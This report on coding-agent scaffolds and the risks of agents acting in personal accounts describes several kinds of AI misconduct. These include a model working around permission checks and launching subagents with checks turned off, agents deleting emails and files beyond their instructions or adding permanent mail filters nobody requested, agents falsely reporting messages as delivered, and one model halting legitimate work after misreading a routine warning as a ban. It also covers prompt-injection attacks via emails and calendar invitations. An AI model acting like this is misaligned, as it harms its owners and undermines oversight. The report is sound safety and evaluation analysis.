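Neither Claude Code nor Codex was significantly better than METR's own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Raising Opus's token budget from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed its result in Claude Code.

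The test covered only two models, and its time horizon estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate difference. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, might also have done better in Codex than GPT-5 did, though METR doubted that its horizon would be more than twice as long.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They too found similar success rates but very different token use. Their figures for tokens per solved task include tokens used in failed attempts.

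| Scaffold | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

With 50 tasks, even the eight-point gap for MiniMax could be chance. The fortyfold difference in tokens is far too large to be chance, but part of it may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. With Qwen, Goose's total works out to only about 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. That seems too few to include the instructions and the growing record, which a model normally processes again every turn. Goose doesn't break down its total, and Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes.

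With both models, agents also failed in different ways depending on the scaffold. Agents in Goose usually stopped when they got stuck. Agents in OpenHands more often handed in a wrong solution or ran out of turns. Agents in OpenCode never handed in a wrong solution but sometimes ran out of time, and on average they spent about two turns per task without changing a file or issuing a new command. For someone supervising an agent, having it stop when stuck instead of handing in a wrong solution may matter more than two extra points of success.

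In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026), Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. They also repeated many of the runs with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an identical rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Changing the scaffold also typically changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%.

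On 391 other tasks from the same benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. The scaffold also made little difference outside programming. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash edited spreadsheets correctly in 87% to 89% of tasks, depending on the scaffold.

Many published gaps are larger. Liu and Han, for example, mention a spread of 23.8 points across six scaffolds in *Harness-Bench* (2026). But they point out that such figures nearly always come from one run per combination, and ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to six points.

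### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A scaffold's effect is always measured against another scaffold, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on using the leaderboard's generalist scaffold as the baseline. If they had chosen one without tools, many of the other scaffolds would have looked much more effective.

METR's baseline was strong, since ReAct and Triframe already let the model run code and react to the results. GPT-5 shows how much this matters. On the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, it scored 49.6% in Codex and 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). Compared with mini-SWE-agent, Codex looks excellent. Compared with Triframe, it had no advantage. (The tasks also differ, so the baseline may not be the only reason.)

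A scaffold that is badly connected to the benchmark makes an even weaker baseline. In one study that Liu and Han cite, the same scaffold solved 19.1% of the tasks with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Comparing the 19.1% with another scaffold's score would mostly measure the quality of the connection.

Changing the scaffold also affects accuracy and cost differently. Two agents can make the same correction to a program even if one rereads far more text. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode, the cheapest of the three scaffolds, and chance could explain any lead it had over OpenCode in tasks solved.

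However, a simpler scaffold can use more tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with Claude Code's 104, and it used the most tokens because it never compacts its record of earlier steps.

When spending is limited, an expensive scaffold can lower an agent's success rate because the agent runs out of money before it finishes. Gundlach and colleagues compared accuracy at a given cost, so wasteful scaffolds scored worse. METR gave its agents generous budgets, so waste had little effect on their scores. Both findings can be right, because a scaffold can matter a great deal when the budget is one dollar per task and very little when it is a hundred.

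Claude Code and Codex are also designed mainly for programmers who check on the work and answer questions, whereas METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a short report and an offer to do more "if you want", although nobody was there to reply. If a user were there, the offer could lead to a better result. Tests without a user can't measure that benefit, or the benefit of an approval prompt that stops an agent from sending a mistaken email.

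### How changing the scaffold reverses a ranking

The remaining reason is the fit between a model and a scaffold. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested it in October with 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. One of the benchmarks was a set of 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra solved the following numbers of them:

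| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | Claude by 5 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | GPT by 8 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | GPT by 11 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | GPT by 19 |
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 31 | 35 | GPT by 4 |

The same two models would rank in opposite order on leaderboards that used different scaffolds. Claude would lead GPT 57% to 49% with OpenHands, but GPT would lead Claude 60% to 30% with PI.

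Each combination had only one scored run per task, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck. But the gap changed by 24 tasks between OpenHands and PI, which is very unlikely to be chance.

Li and colleagues read many of the runs and concluded that much depends on how a scaffold reports failures to the model. PI, for example, sets no time limit on commands, so if a command hangs, the model gets no result and can't try anything else. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most of its commands, so it needed little help from the scaffold. Across all five models and two of the benchmarks, 34 runs in PI were left waiting for a command that never finished, which may explain part of Claude's poor result there.

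A different error hurt Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It often issued edit commands without the text to insert. OpenHands stops a run when the agent repeats the same failing action, and this rule ended 48 of Kimi's runs. In one of them, Kimi had finished designing its solution, but it sent the same faulty edit four times and was cut off before it had written any code. With the same design, it passed the task in two other scaffolds. Kimi scored highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 6 to 11 points.

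A company's own scaffold does not always suit its models best. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on the other two benchmarks, but Codex was never the best for GPT. The fit between model and scaffold also affects cost. GPT-6 Astra had 38 successes in PI at $4.66 per task attempted, and 33 in DeepSeek's scaffold at $19.94.

### Expressing the gain as training compute

Tom Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt in 2023 to put scaffolds on the same scale as other improvements. Developers can usually make a model better by training it with more computing power, so one can ask how much more it would take to match what the scaffold adds. The answer is the compute-equivalent gain, *g*:

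performance(training compute *C*, with scaffold) = performance(training compute *g* × *C*, without scaffold)

Suppose a scaffold raises a model's success rate from 40% to 55%. If a model without the scaffold would need ten times the training compute to reach 55%, then *g* is 10.

According to Gundlach and colleagues, Davidson's team found gains of 10 to 100 for some of the techniques it examined, not all of which were scaffolds. The gain was about 10 for LATS, a scaffold that explores different sequences of actions as branches of a tree.

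A single value of *g* is meaningful only if a scaffold helps different models by a similar amount. The newer results make that doubtful, since PI would have a large gain for GPT-6 Astra and perhaps a negative effect for Claude, depending on the baseline. The measure also fails for scaffolds that give a model access to tools. No amount of training can put today's calendar in a model's weights, so *g* would be infinite for a task that requires it. The measure works best for scaffolds that organise a model's thinking, on tasks the model could in principle do alone.

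### Will training absorb what scaffolds do?

Some researchers expect models to learn to do what scaffolds now do for them, making elaborate scaffolds unnecessary. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* connects this idea to the essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In that essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually outperform methods built on people's knowledge of a task.

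The best evidence on this question comes from *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), which uses MLE-bench, a collection of past machine-learning competitions. An agent gets a medal if its entry would have earned one among the human competitors. The researchers started with a model that could only write a complete program and receive the error message if it failed, then added one feature at a time.

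Letting the model use files and a command line made by far the largest difference. After that, elaborate methods of searching for solutions did not differ significantly from one another. The researchers got a higher medal rate by letting a single agent work for 24 hours with a few simple tools and a reminder to continue whenever it stopped. Adding agents didn't help in a test on 14 competitions, where one agent working alone won medals in 56% of its runs and three that could message each other won medals in 33%.

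Brilliantov and colleagues then compared the single agent with four published scaffolds made for this kind of work. With GLM 5.2, the single agent won medals in 62.5% of the competitions, and the best of the four scaffolds won them in 47.1%. The single agent matched or beat the elaborate scaffolds with every strong model. One of the four appeared to be ahead only with Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, and that lead could have been chance. In the logs, the strong models tried out different approaches, reused their earlier code and combined their best results near the end without a scaffold's instructions, which may explain why the elaborate scaffolds gave them no advantage.

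The simple agent's model calls cost about $12 per run, compared with $2 for one of the elaborate scaffolds, because it kept rereading a record that grew longer. The hardware cost more than either.

Training can also teach a model persistence, which scaffolds often try to impose. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproducing published research. The records were too long for the context window, so the team cut them into overlapping pieces and put the task description at the start of each. The model's average run grew from 115 turns to 733, and its score on a test of the same kind of work rose from 38.6% to 55.9%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 62.6%. The scaffold still helped, because the team had changed it to make the agent read the whole paper and to block the tool for ending the task during the early part of a run.

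Anthropic's engineers also raised Claude's performance well above its baseline with better instructions and scaffolds, until the gains levelled off. With newer models, they could later remove some of the parts they had added.

On the other side, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, argue that a model can't always learn to do alone what the same model does in a scaffold. Their reasoning begins with a map on which the model can answer only one kind of question, whether a road leads directly from one place to another. A scaffold can use these answers to find out whether any route connects the start to the goal:

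```
reached = {start}
repeat until nothing new is added:
    for each place a in reached and each place b outside it:
        if the model finds a road from a to b: add b to reached
answer "yes" if the goal is in reached
```

Each question is trivial, but the number of questions grows with the map. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of sequential computation for each token it writes. Gai and colleagues prove that a model of fixed depth cannot solve the route problem for every map if the length of its written reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the map's size. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that the class of problems called NL is not contained in the class TC⁰.

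Their experiments agree with the theory. A scaffold that made up to 85 calls to a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and combined the answers solved 43.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems. The researchers then trained the same model on records of the scaffold's work so that it could solve each problem in a single call, but its score levelled off at about 36%. Training a larger version, with 4 billion parameters, closed the gap.

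This limit applies to models of the same size with short reasoning. In other experiments, longer written reasoning also closed the gap, as the theory allows, because a model that writes down every place it has reached keeps the record that the scaffold would otherwise keep. The leading models of late 2026 are large and reason at length, so in practice developers can get around the limit. But they could also put a scaffold around the larger model, and the same argument would then apply to harder problems.

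A more practical objection is that strong models still depend on their scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 solved between 19 and 36 of the same 63 tasks, depending on the scaffold. Training may increase this dependence. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on the records of one scaffold lost up to 29 points when they moved to another. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that companies will increasingly develop models and scaffolds together, and they expect scaffolds to matter at least as much as they do now. Liu and Han's own results give that prediction only limited support, since Opus 5.5 did about as well in two scaffolds from other developers as in Claude Code.

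Models may also take over scaffold design without making scaffolds unnecessary. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models build scaffolds that improve weaker ones. An office could use an expensive model once to design a scaffold, then use a cheaper model within it every day.

The two sides are partly talking about different parts of the scaffold. Training has already replaced much of the scaffolding that directed a model's thinking, such as instructions to plan, search or check its work, at least for strong models on well-tested kinds of work. It can't replace the parts that connect the model to the world, because however capable the model is, something outside it has to store the access token, start a run at seven in the morning and keep a log that survives a crash. Even the single agent on MLE-bench had files, a command line and a program that prompted it to continue. Scaffolds may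 well get simpler, but an agent that handles someone's calendar will still need one.

### What evaluators should report

The right score to report depends on what the reader needs to decide. A company choosing an assistant should look at results for the scaffold its employees will use. If that is Claude Code or Codex, the relevant Terminal-Bench 4 scores are 49% for Claude Opus 5 and 56% for GPT-6 Astra, and it doesn't matter that Claude does better in OpenHands.

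To find the most a model can do, for instance when judging whether it is dangerous, evaluators should test several scaffolds and take the best result, as Gundlach and colleagues recommend. The best results were nearly equal, at 57% for Claude and 60% for GPT. But picking the highest of several noisy scores overstates ability. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each of 63 tasks with any of four scaffolds, its best score would average about 36 tasks, compared with 31 or 32 for a single scaffold. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

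A score from a single scaffold is best treated as a lower bound on what the model could do with better elicitation. According to Starace, METR describes its time horizons this way, and it spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the rest. A lower bound is useful for showing that a model can do a task but is only weak evidence that it can't.

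Even a lower bound can be too high if the agent looks up the answer instead of working it out. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published correction from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off web access.

A company can also skew comparisons between models by choosing whichever scaffold makes its own model look best. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes that benchmarks either require the same scaffold for every model or test each model in several and publish how much the results vary. A fixed scaffold makes comparison simpler, but it can also determine which model scores higher, as the comparison of Claude and GPT shows. It also gives developers less reason to improve scaffolds.

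Whichever score they choose, evaluators should name the scaffold and its version, report the cost, and repeat at least one run unchanged. The repeat matters most for small tests. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points between two scaffolds would be statistically significant only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a test would detect a difference of five points four times out of five.

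## What can go wrong when an agent acts in a person's real accounts?

An agent in someone's real accounts can make mistakes that its owner can't undo, and other people can mislead it with the text they send. Both risks grow with the agent's access, so its usefulness is limited by how much access its owner is willing to give it. An agent with permission to read a calendar can report that a dentist's appointment clashes with a meeting. It also needs permission to change events before it can move the appointment, and permission to send email before it can tell Ana about the change. At the launch of dots, Sam Altman compared using one to delegating to a "chief of staff", according to CBS News, but most people would want to watch a new chief of staff work for a while before giving them access to their inbox.

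How much to permit depends on what a mistake costs as well as how often it happens. As a rough rule, it makes sense to let an agent take an action alone if:

probability of a mistake × time needed to put it right < time saved

Suppose that an agent saves the user two minutes by sending a routine email, and that a mistaken email leads to five hours of phone calls and apologies. The agent saves time overall only if it makes fewer than one mistake in 150 emails. If the user could undo each mistake in four minutes, the agent would still save time if it were wrong almost half the time.

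### Mistakes that the owner cannot undo

An agent with access to a person's accounts can take actions that nobody can undo, such as sending emails, permanently deleting files or accepting commitments. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her main inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and not to act until she said so. It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Yue said she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

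AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during compaction. The entry describes the agent only as having tried to delete emails. This is the same kind of loss as the speaker's train in the workshop example, except that here the missing detail was the rule that kept the agent from acting. OpenClaw had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but that inbox was smaller and presumably never filled the context window, so the test couldn't reveal the problem.

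On 4 November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude's apology: "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". The apology is a plausible continuation of an angry conversation, but it doesn't explain what went wrong. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude got the files back because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where the agent couldn't reach them.

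Cross also describes a case from September in which the cause is clearer. A user told Claude Code to change only a test copy of a project. The copy contained a Windows directory junction, a folder entry that leads to a folder somewhere else, and the agent misjudged where the copy ended. It deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds, so a person watching the screen could hardly have stopped it in time.

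Some owners have no backup of the files an agent might delete. An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

### Instructions in other people's messages

In a prompt injection, an agent treats text in an email, invitation or web page as an instruction. An ordinary mail program only displays a sentence such as "forward this to everyone", but an agent might act on it. This can happen because a language model receives the scaffold's instructions, the user's request and any email the agent has read as one sequence of tokens. The scaffold marks where each part begins, and developers train models to obey the user and to treat the contents of an email as information. But this is a learned tendency that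 no part of the network enforces.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instructions and may follow them. A calendar invitation can carry such instructions too, and anyone who knows a person's address can usually send one. This can happen without the user opening the message or making any mistake, and during a scheduled run the user may be asleep.

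Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that models may never fully overcome prompt injection because they can't reliably separate data from instructions, according to SuperAlign. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, The Decoder reports. The practical question is therefore how often the attacks work.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on the largest test, a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempted attacks on 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker normally can't. A model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did.

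Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition, built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that worked on many models. Anthropic reports that 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

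Two other tests found higher rates for single attacks. In *LivePI* (2026), attacks by email succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model, and attacks through group chats worked on every model. *INFUSE* (October 2026) classed an average of 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised. The attacks also disrupted the work the user had asked for. GPT-4o Mini, an old model, scored 77.5% without an attack and 62.6% with one.

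Even a success rate of 0.1% is uncomfortable, because sending email costs almost nothing. Someone who sent the same message to a thousand agents could expect one to obey it. Ordinary attackers would probably succeed less often, since the benchmark contains attacks that had already proved effective.

A fixed collection of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September, Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, and the model's rate was 4.8%, though other changes to the test may explain part of the rise.

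Anthropic therefore also uses an automated attacker that improves its attacks by trial and error. The strongest version trained on the same 40 programming scenarios it was then tested on, with 200 attempts at each. Few real attackers could practise on their target like this. Against Fable 5.1, 57% of its attempts succeeded. The figure was 13% with Anthropic's probes, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

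Every successful attack in that test was against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a filter blocks Fable from answering on a subject such as cybersecurity. So an agent's resistance to attack can depend on a model that its owner didn't choose and may not know about.

Attacks on agents nevertheless seem to be succeeding less often. In February, an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. In a similar test in September, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 scenarios.

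### Capability and safety in the same test

In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) measured how much work agents complete and how much harm they cause while doing it. They built copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack and wrote 44 tasks. Twenty are ordinary jobs, such as updating a rota after checking who is on holiday. The other 24 contain a trap, such as a confidential document, a protected email among those the agent is asked to delete, or an instruction planted in a file.

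An agent scores from 0 to 1 on an ordinary task. On a task with a trap, it scores from −1 to 1, and gets 0 if it does nothing. Irreversible harm, such as sending salary data outside the company, brings the score below zero, but leaving something out doesn't.

The researchers tested six models in OpenClaw, and most of them in a second scaffold as well. They also varied two sets of instructions, namely guides to the applications' commands and a page of ten general rules, five of them about safety. Without either set, the models in OpenClaw completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks and did harm in at most 4% of the runs with traps. They were safe mainly because they couldn't work the applications. With both sets, the results in OpenClaw were as follows:

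| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Trap tasks with a harmful action | Trap tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

The table is a poor guide to which model is safest. With only 24 trap tasks, Opus's true rate of harm could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 40%, and none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. GPT-5.4's rate is also low partly because it stopped working in 39 runs, after reading a routine warning from the test software as a prohibition. The results do suggest that a more capable model isn't automatically safer.

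The rates of harm would be lower in ordinary use, since Li and colleagues designed the traps to provoke mistakes. The models date from early 2026. The team had also refined its instructions on the same tasks, which probably inflated the completion rates.

Some of the harm came from agents doing more than the user asked. For example, when a user wanted a one-time inbox clean-up, Opus 4.6 set up more than 23 permanent mail filters. Tasks that spanned several applications led to harmful actions about ten percentage points more often than tasks in a single application, though they were also more complicated.

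In another task, a legal review warned against amending any contracts until the company had notified its clients. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, noticed the warning, but one of the ten rules required it to reject instructions embedded in documents, so it dismissed the warning as an injection and changed all five contracts. An agent can't ignore every instruction it reads in a document, because many of a company's legitimate rules appear in documents.

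### Limiting what the agent can do

Read-only access is the strictest safeguard in common use. It prevents an agent from sending, changing or deleting anything. The agent can still give its owner a wrong summary, and an injected instruction can distort that summary, but this does no further harm unless the owner acts on it. The drawback is that the owner has to carry out every step, such as booking a meeting in a free hour the agent has found.

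With draft-only access, the agent also writes emails and prepares changes, and the owner sends or applies them. This prevents mistaken messages as long as the owner reads the drafts properly. It works well for a single reply, but arranging a time with five people may take a dozen emails, and the work stops at each one until the owner returns to send it.

Spending caps limit the loss from a bad purchase, whether the cause is a mistake or an injection. According to Newsroom America, Gemini's Task mode has spending caps and runs in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. A cap barely restricts an agent on small errands, but an agent with a €200 limit can't book a €250 flight. The cap has to cover total spending as well as each purchase, or the agent could spend €1,000 in five permitted purchases of €200.

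The same idea would work for actions that don't involve money. A scaffold that allowed 20 deletions an hour would have saved most of Yue's emails and nearly all of the 48,000 files. The owner would have to lift the limit for a genuine clean-up.

### Approvals in a task of 30 steps

An approval prompt stops the agent before a chosen kind of action until the user agrees. How much this reduces the agent's autonomy depends on which actions need approval. Suppose moving a team dinner to another date takes an agent 30 tool calls. The rule could require approval for every call, as AutoGPT did by default, or only for calls that send something to another person, spend money or delete something.

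| Kind of step | Steps | Approvals, every call | Approvals, consequential calls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading emails, calendars and restaurant pages | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Writing drafts, notes and private calendar entries | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sending emails to guests | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Paying the restaurant's deposit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deleting the old calendar event | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 7 |

If the user takes an average of ten minutes to answer each request and the agent waits, the first rule adds five hours to the job and the second adds 70 minutes. Letting the user approve all five emails together on one screen would cut the seven approvals to three.

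The first rule may not even be safer, because 23 of the 30 questions concern harmless steps, and someone who has clicked "yes" twenty times is likely to stop reading. But the second rule relies on the scaffold sorting the calls correctly. It can't do that by tool name alone, because `create_event` makes a private calendar entry if the event has no guests but emails the guests if there are any.

A rule of this kind belongs in the scaffold's code. Yue's rule was a sentence in the record, so compaction could remove it. If the scaffold had blocked every deletion until she clicked to approve it, the inbox would have been safe even after the agent lost the instruction. Rules in code can still fail if the agent can change the settings. While monitoring use by its own staff, Anthropic found rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it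 started subagents with the checks turned off. Together with cases of working around safety filters, these made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

Software can also answer some of the questions in the user's place. Claude Code's default "auto mode" combines the injection probes with a second program that blocks tool calls it classes as dangerous. In a test of 110 browser scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.6% of the time without these protections and never with them. The attacks had been developed against an older model, so new ones might succeed more often. Auto mode leaves the agent much more autonomy than asking a person does, but it can't take account of a private promise the user has made to spend Friday evening with somebody else.

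### Separate accounts, logs and undo

An agent can have its own account instead of using its owner's. *Microsoft launches Scout personal agent for 365 work* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Scout has its own account, that its credentials cover only the task at hand, and that the company's data protection rules apply before it sends or writes anything. If an agent is misled, a separate account limits it to what people have shared with it. The account also shows whether the agent or the employee sent a message, and an administrator can shut the agent out without locking out the employee. However, somebody has to share each calendar and folder with the agent, and it will get stuck on a job that needs one they forgot.

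Logs of an agent's actions let the owner find a mistake, work out the cause and stop it from happening again, though they don't prevent the first one. They take away almost none of the agent's autonomy, but someone has to read them. In ClawsBench, GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 failed to find the right channel, posted messages to Slack's own automated assistant instead, and then reported that they had reached the intended person. A log of the tool calls would show the real recipient.

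Being able to undo the agent's actions doesn't reduce its autonomy either, and may allow its owner to grant more. The backups have to be out of the agent's reach, as Baude's Dropbox versions were, because otherwise the agent could delete them by mistake. Undo works best for files. Restoring a deleted meeting puts it back in the calendar, but the guests have already received the cancellation and may have made other plans. For email, the nearest equivalent is a delay before sending. If the scaffold holds each message for ten minutes, an owner who checks the outbox in time can stop it.

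## Is a language model in a scaffold a proto-AGI?

"Proto-AGI" means an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, but there is no agreed test for one. The agents of late 2026 closely match the design Leo Gao had in mind when he used the term in 2020, although most of their abilities come from training. Under later definitions of AGI, the answer depends on whether an agent's notes count as memory and whether one judges the model or the whole system.

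### Gao's proposal

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had no memory of past conversations and could not pursue a goal. Gao (2020), in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, suggested that software around a better model could supply both. His argument starts with what a model learns by predicting text. Its average error cannot fall below the entropy of the text, the part that is truly unpredictable:

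*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of a text *x*. A model first approaches this limit by learning spelling and grammar. After that, it can only improve by getting better at logic and at predicting how people and things behave. For example, knowing that glass breaks helps it predict what follows when a character in a story drops a glass. A good enough language model would therefore contain a world model, a usable representation of what leads to what, which anyone could consult by asking questions.

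Gao then turned the world model into an agent. In simplified form, his design looks like this:

```
options  = model("I am in this situation: ... I could do these things:")
for each option:
    let the model imagine several ways that events might continue
    value = average result, as estimated by the model
best     = the option with the highest value
subgoals = model("Break this into smaller steps: " + best)
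carry out the subgoals as code, typed commands or key presses
state    = model("Summarise what matters: " + state + what happened)
```

If the goal is to own as many paperclips as possible, one option might be to spend $100 on the cheapest ones on eBay. The model would estimate how many paperclips the agent would then have. For the search, Gao proposed Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to play Go. It samples many possible sequences of moves instead of examining them all.

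Gao thought GPT-3 was not good enough for this. He assumed that larger models would have better world models, but considered this the assumption most likely to be wrong. If it held, he saw "a concrete path to proto-AGI".

| Part of Gao's design | Agents of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Acting through code, commands and key presses | Standard |
| State kept as text, with old material pruned | Standard, as notes and compaction |
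| Sub-goals | Common, often without a separate call to the model |
| Converting screenshots into text | Mostly unnecessary, since models accept images |
| Tree search over imagined results | Rare in widely used products |

Most agents don't need the tree search, because they can take one step and look at the real result. An agent can easily read a calendar, for example, so it has little reason to imagine what is in it. The search can also pick a bad option, because the one with the highest estimated value is often one that the model has overestimated. Reasoning models do try out and reject possibilities in their own text, but they learned to do this in training.

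Later models did get much better at anticipating the results of their actions. One rough sign is METR's time horizon, which grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 455*). Larger models were only part of the reason. Developers also trained models on whole tasks, whereas Gao mentioned further training only in a footnote, as something to try if simple requests didn't work. Strong models now need little of his scaffolding for programming. In Liu and Han's test, Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well with only a command line as in Claude Code.

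### Herd's argument about memory and self-control

Seth Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying decision-making in the brain, made a related argument in 2023, after AutoGPT appeared. He thought the main human capacities language models lacked were episodic memory (memory of particular past events) and executive function (the ability to direct one's own thinking, for example by keeping a goal in mind or noticing that an approach isn't working). He expected scaffolds to add both, and each to make the other more useful.

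In one of his examples, an agent fails to order a hairbrush. Executive function identifies what went wrong, which determines which memories the agent should retrieve. If the order itself failed, memories of past orders from similar websites would help. If the agent couldn't find a hairbrush, a memory of someone using another name for one would help.

Whether two parts of a system reinforce each other can be measured by testing all four combinations:

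interaction = score with both − score with the first − score with the second + score with neither

A positive result means that the two parts together add more than the sum of their separate gains. The OneDayAgent experiment tested all four combinations of subtasks and a final check, which are both forms of executive function. The interaction was 0.821 − 0.804 − 0.804 + 0.771, or −0.016, so the two parts did not reinforce each other. But a difference this small could be chance, and memory was on in every version, so the experiment doesn't test the pair Herd had in mind.

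The PEARL experiment on choosing between meetings fits his argument better. The small model would have been wrong 23% of the time if the gains from notes alone and from training on examples alone had simply added up. With notes and training in how to use them, it was wrong 12% of the time. But the training methods differed too, so notes may not explain the whole gap. Still, LOCA-bench found that memory files helped two stronger models and seemed to hurt a weaker one. Memory appears to reinforce other abilities, but the ability to use it well comes largely from training.

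Much the same happened with executive function. Herd wrote that a language model by itself could not stop to predict the results of a decision before making it. Reasoning models now do this without a scaffold prompting them. He had warned that progress in large models might overtake scaffolding. He also predicted that scaffolds would be cheap enough for individuals and small companies to contribute, and OpenClaw is a good example.

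### Levels of AGI

In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework called Levels of AGI. It divides systems into narrow ones and general ones, which can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It then compares a system's performance on most of these tasks with that of people:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
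| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The researchers rated ChatGPT as an "Emerging AGI" in 2023. If that is what proto-AGI means, a chat model already qualified without tools or a task list. Whether a scaffold can raise a model to the Competent level is a more interesting question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, noted that systems from around 2024 were still Emerging on this scale. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they also criticised the division between narrow and general systems, and proposed five levels of generality based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters.

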